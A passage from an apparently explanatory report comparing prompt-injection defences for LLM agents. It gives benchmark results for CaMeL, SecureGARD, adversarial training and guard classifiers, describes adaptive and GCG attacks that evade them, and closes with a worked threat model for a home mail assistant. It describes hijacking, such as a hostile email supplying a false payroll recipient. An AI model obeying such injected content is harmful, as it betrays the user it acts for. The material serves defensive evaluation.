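| Qwen3.8-Flash | None | 2.8% | 87.3% | 2.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | CaMeL | 0% | 29.1% | 0% | 0% |
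| Qwen3.8-Flash | SecureGARD | 0% | 61.4% | 0% | 26.7% |

For Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, SecureGARD prevented the 2.2% of attacks that would have succeeded but lowered task completion by 46.6 points. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that sorts photos. CaMeL's effect on task completion also varies. With Qwen3 4B on AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%, while task completion fell only from 61.9% to 57.7%.

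SecureGARD's 0% attack success rate may not hold against attacks adapted to it. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini. In 421 of them, a processing step altered something the agent read before it reached the model. The model proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs. The action rules blocked or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and one went ahead in 26, though none completed the attacker's goal. Much of the protection may therefore come from cleaning the text, which an attacker might learn to evade. Xiong and colleagues report no attacks adapted to SecureGARD, and they caution that seeing no successes is not a guarantee. In *PISmith*, an adaptive attack reached a success rate of 0.95 against GPT-5 Nano on a benchmark where every fixed attack had failed.

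Restrictions also depend on the agent having well-defined tools. *INFUSE* adapted CaMeL's principle, and a permission system called Progent, to agents that can run any shell command. Neither adaptation measurably reduced ASR, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% in three of the four models with completion figures. These were simplified versions, so the results aren't evidence against the original designs, but they suggest that an agent with an unrestricted command line is hard to protect with such restrictions.

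### What a larger model adds to a defended agent

Xiong and colleagues ran SecureGARD with five different models on AgentDojo. The ASR was 0% with all of them, but the share of clean tasks completed ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%, with more capable models completing more. Meta-SecAlign's two Qwen models showed a similar pattern. After training, the 27B completed twice as many tasks as the 4B and had a slightly higher ASR.

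Those attacks were fixed. He and colleagues also used an adaptive search that makes up to 248 attempts per task, keeping and rewriting its most promising injections:

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR after PIPETTE training | User's task completed under attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |

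Without the defence, the 8B model looks by far the most secure, but it completed only about a third of the users' tasks, so it may have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Training lowered the ASR far more than choosing a different one of these model sizes would have. The rates after training represent one, four and two hijacked tasks out of 40, too few to rank the models. A 4B model wrote the attacks, and a stronger attacker would probably do better.

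Model age explains part of the difference in usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024. The newer Qwen3 4B has half as many parameters but completed more of AgentDojo's clean tasks (61.9% against 40.2%).

The larger model did worse against a white-box attack. Chen and colleagues used GCG to search for strings that would make their trained models begin a reply with a word of the attacker's choosing. It succeeded on 20.7% of examples at 8B and 47.1% at 70B, down from 87.0% and 98.1% before training. The 70B had resisted *INFUSE*'s fixed attacks at least as well as the 8B, but GCG succeeded against it more than twice as often. The two models come from different Llama releases and had different training settings, so size may not be the cause. Still, someone who chose the 70B for its low score on fixed attacks would be exposed to an attacker who downloaded the same weights. Even at 8B, training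 gave limited protection against adaptive attacks. In the 248-attempt search, Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of 12.5%, compared with 17.5% for the original model, a difference of two tasks.

### Small guard models and large ones

A guard model takes up memory that the main model could use, so a small one would suit a home machine. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) asked ten Llama models whether each of 100 adversarial prompts was safe. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 76% of them and the 8B version 33%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, flagged 54%. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small specialised models often do better than large general ones.

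Their test can't establish that, because it contained no harmless prompts. A model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. A general-purpose 1B Llama model scored 73%, almost as high as the best guard model, which suggests that some small models may have scored well only because they often answer "unsafe". The prompts also covered risks such as misinformation and unverified software, which may not be on the list of harms a guard model is trained to detect.

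What a guard is trained to detect seems to matter more than its size. The 8B guards in *INFUSE* were built to moderate chats, and an instruction to change a configuration file contains nothing that chat moderation would flag. PIGuard and PromptGuard are much smaller classifiers trained to detect injections. On AgentDojo with Qwen3 4B, He and colleagues found that PIGuard lowered the average ASR from 33.3% to 3.3% and PromptGuard to 10.3%. PromptGuard stopped nearly all injections that imitated chat formatting but let through 31% of those that used details of the agent's tools.

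PIGuard and PromptGuard both discard the whole document when they flag it, so the agent loses the information it needed. PIGuard reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 44.5% to 33.8%, and PromptGuard reduced it to 25.5%. False alarms also discard legitimate emails. If an owner receives 3,000 legitimate emails a month and a guard wrongly flags 1% of them, the assistant loses 30.

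### An 8B mail assistant

Suppose someone runs an 8B model that reads their mail and sends replies. They are considering a 27B model, whose weights need about 15 GB at 4 bits, compared with about 4 GB for the 8B model. They could also keep the 8B model and separate reading from sending.

In the separated design, one copy of the model reads each message without any tools and returns a summary and a few fixed fields, such as a proposed meeting time. Another part of the program prepares replies from those fields and the owner's instructions. Ordinary code checks the recipient against the address book, and the program sends nothing until the owner approves it. In Xiong and colleagues' example of the recipient check, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and a hostile email supplies a false address for her, described as already verified. The system looks up Dora's real address,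 finds the mismatch and blocks the message.

The recipient check is not enough, because the attacker may be the person the assistant is replying to. When the assistant replies to a stranger, it should therefore have access only to that conversation, not the rest of the mailbox.

To compare the options, assume that a hostile email hijacks the 8B model 20% of the time and the 27B model a quarter less often, as in the Gemma comparison. Assume also that explicit instructions prevent three quarters of hijacks, as on *INFUSE*'s hard subset, and that with separation, the owner and the address check together miss one bad message in ten. These rates are illustrative, and the last column treats the emails as independent.

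| Set-up | Chance of harm per hostile email | At least one success in ten emails |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no defence | 20% | 89% |
| 27B, no defence | 15% | 80% |
| 8B with explicit instructions | 5% | 40% |
| 8B, reading and sending separated | 2% | 18% |
| 27B, reading and sending separated | 1.5% | 14% |

The assumption about the 27B is generous, because in the adaptive tests above the undefended 27B was hijacked far more often than the 8B. The upgrade could therefore increase the risk. The protection from separation also depends less on the attacker's skill. If every hostile email fooled the 8B model but the owner still caught nine bad messages in ten, the chance of harm per email would be 10%. The weak point is the owner's review, since people who approve dozens of routine replies a day may stop reading them.

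Separating reading from sending doesn't prevent an injection from distorting a summary or hiding an urgent message. A 27B model might make fewer such mistakes and would probably write better replies. The owner should separate reading from sending first, since that needs no new hardware, and then decide whether better replies justify buying more memory.
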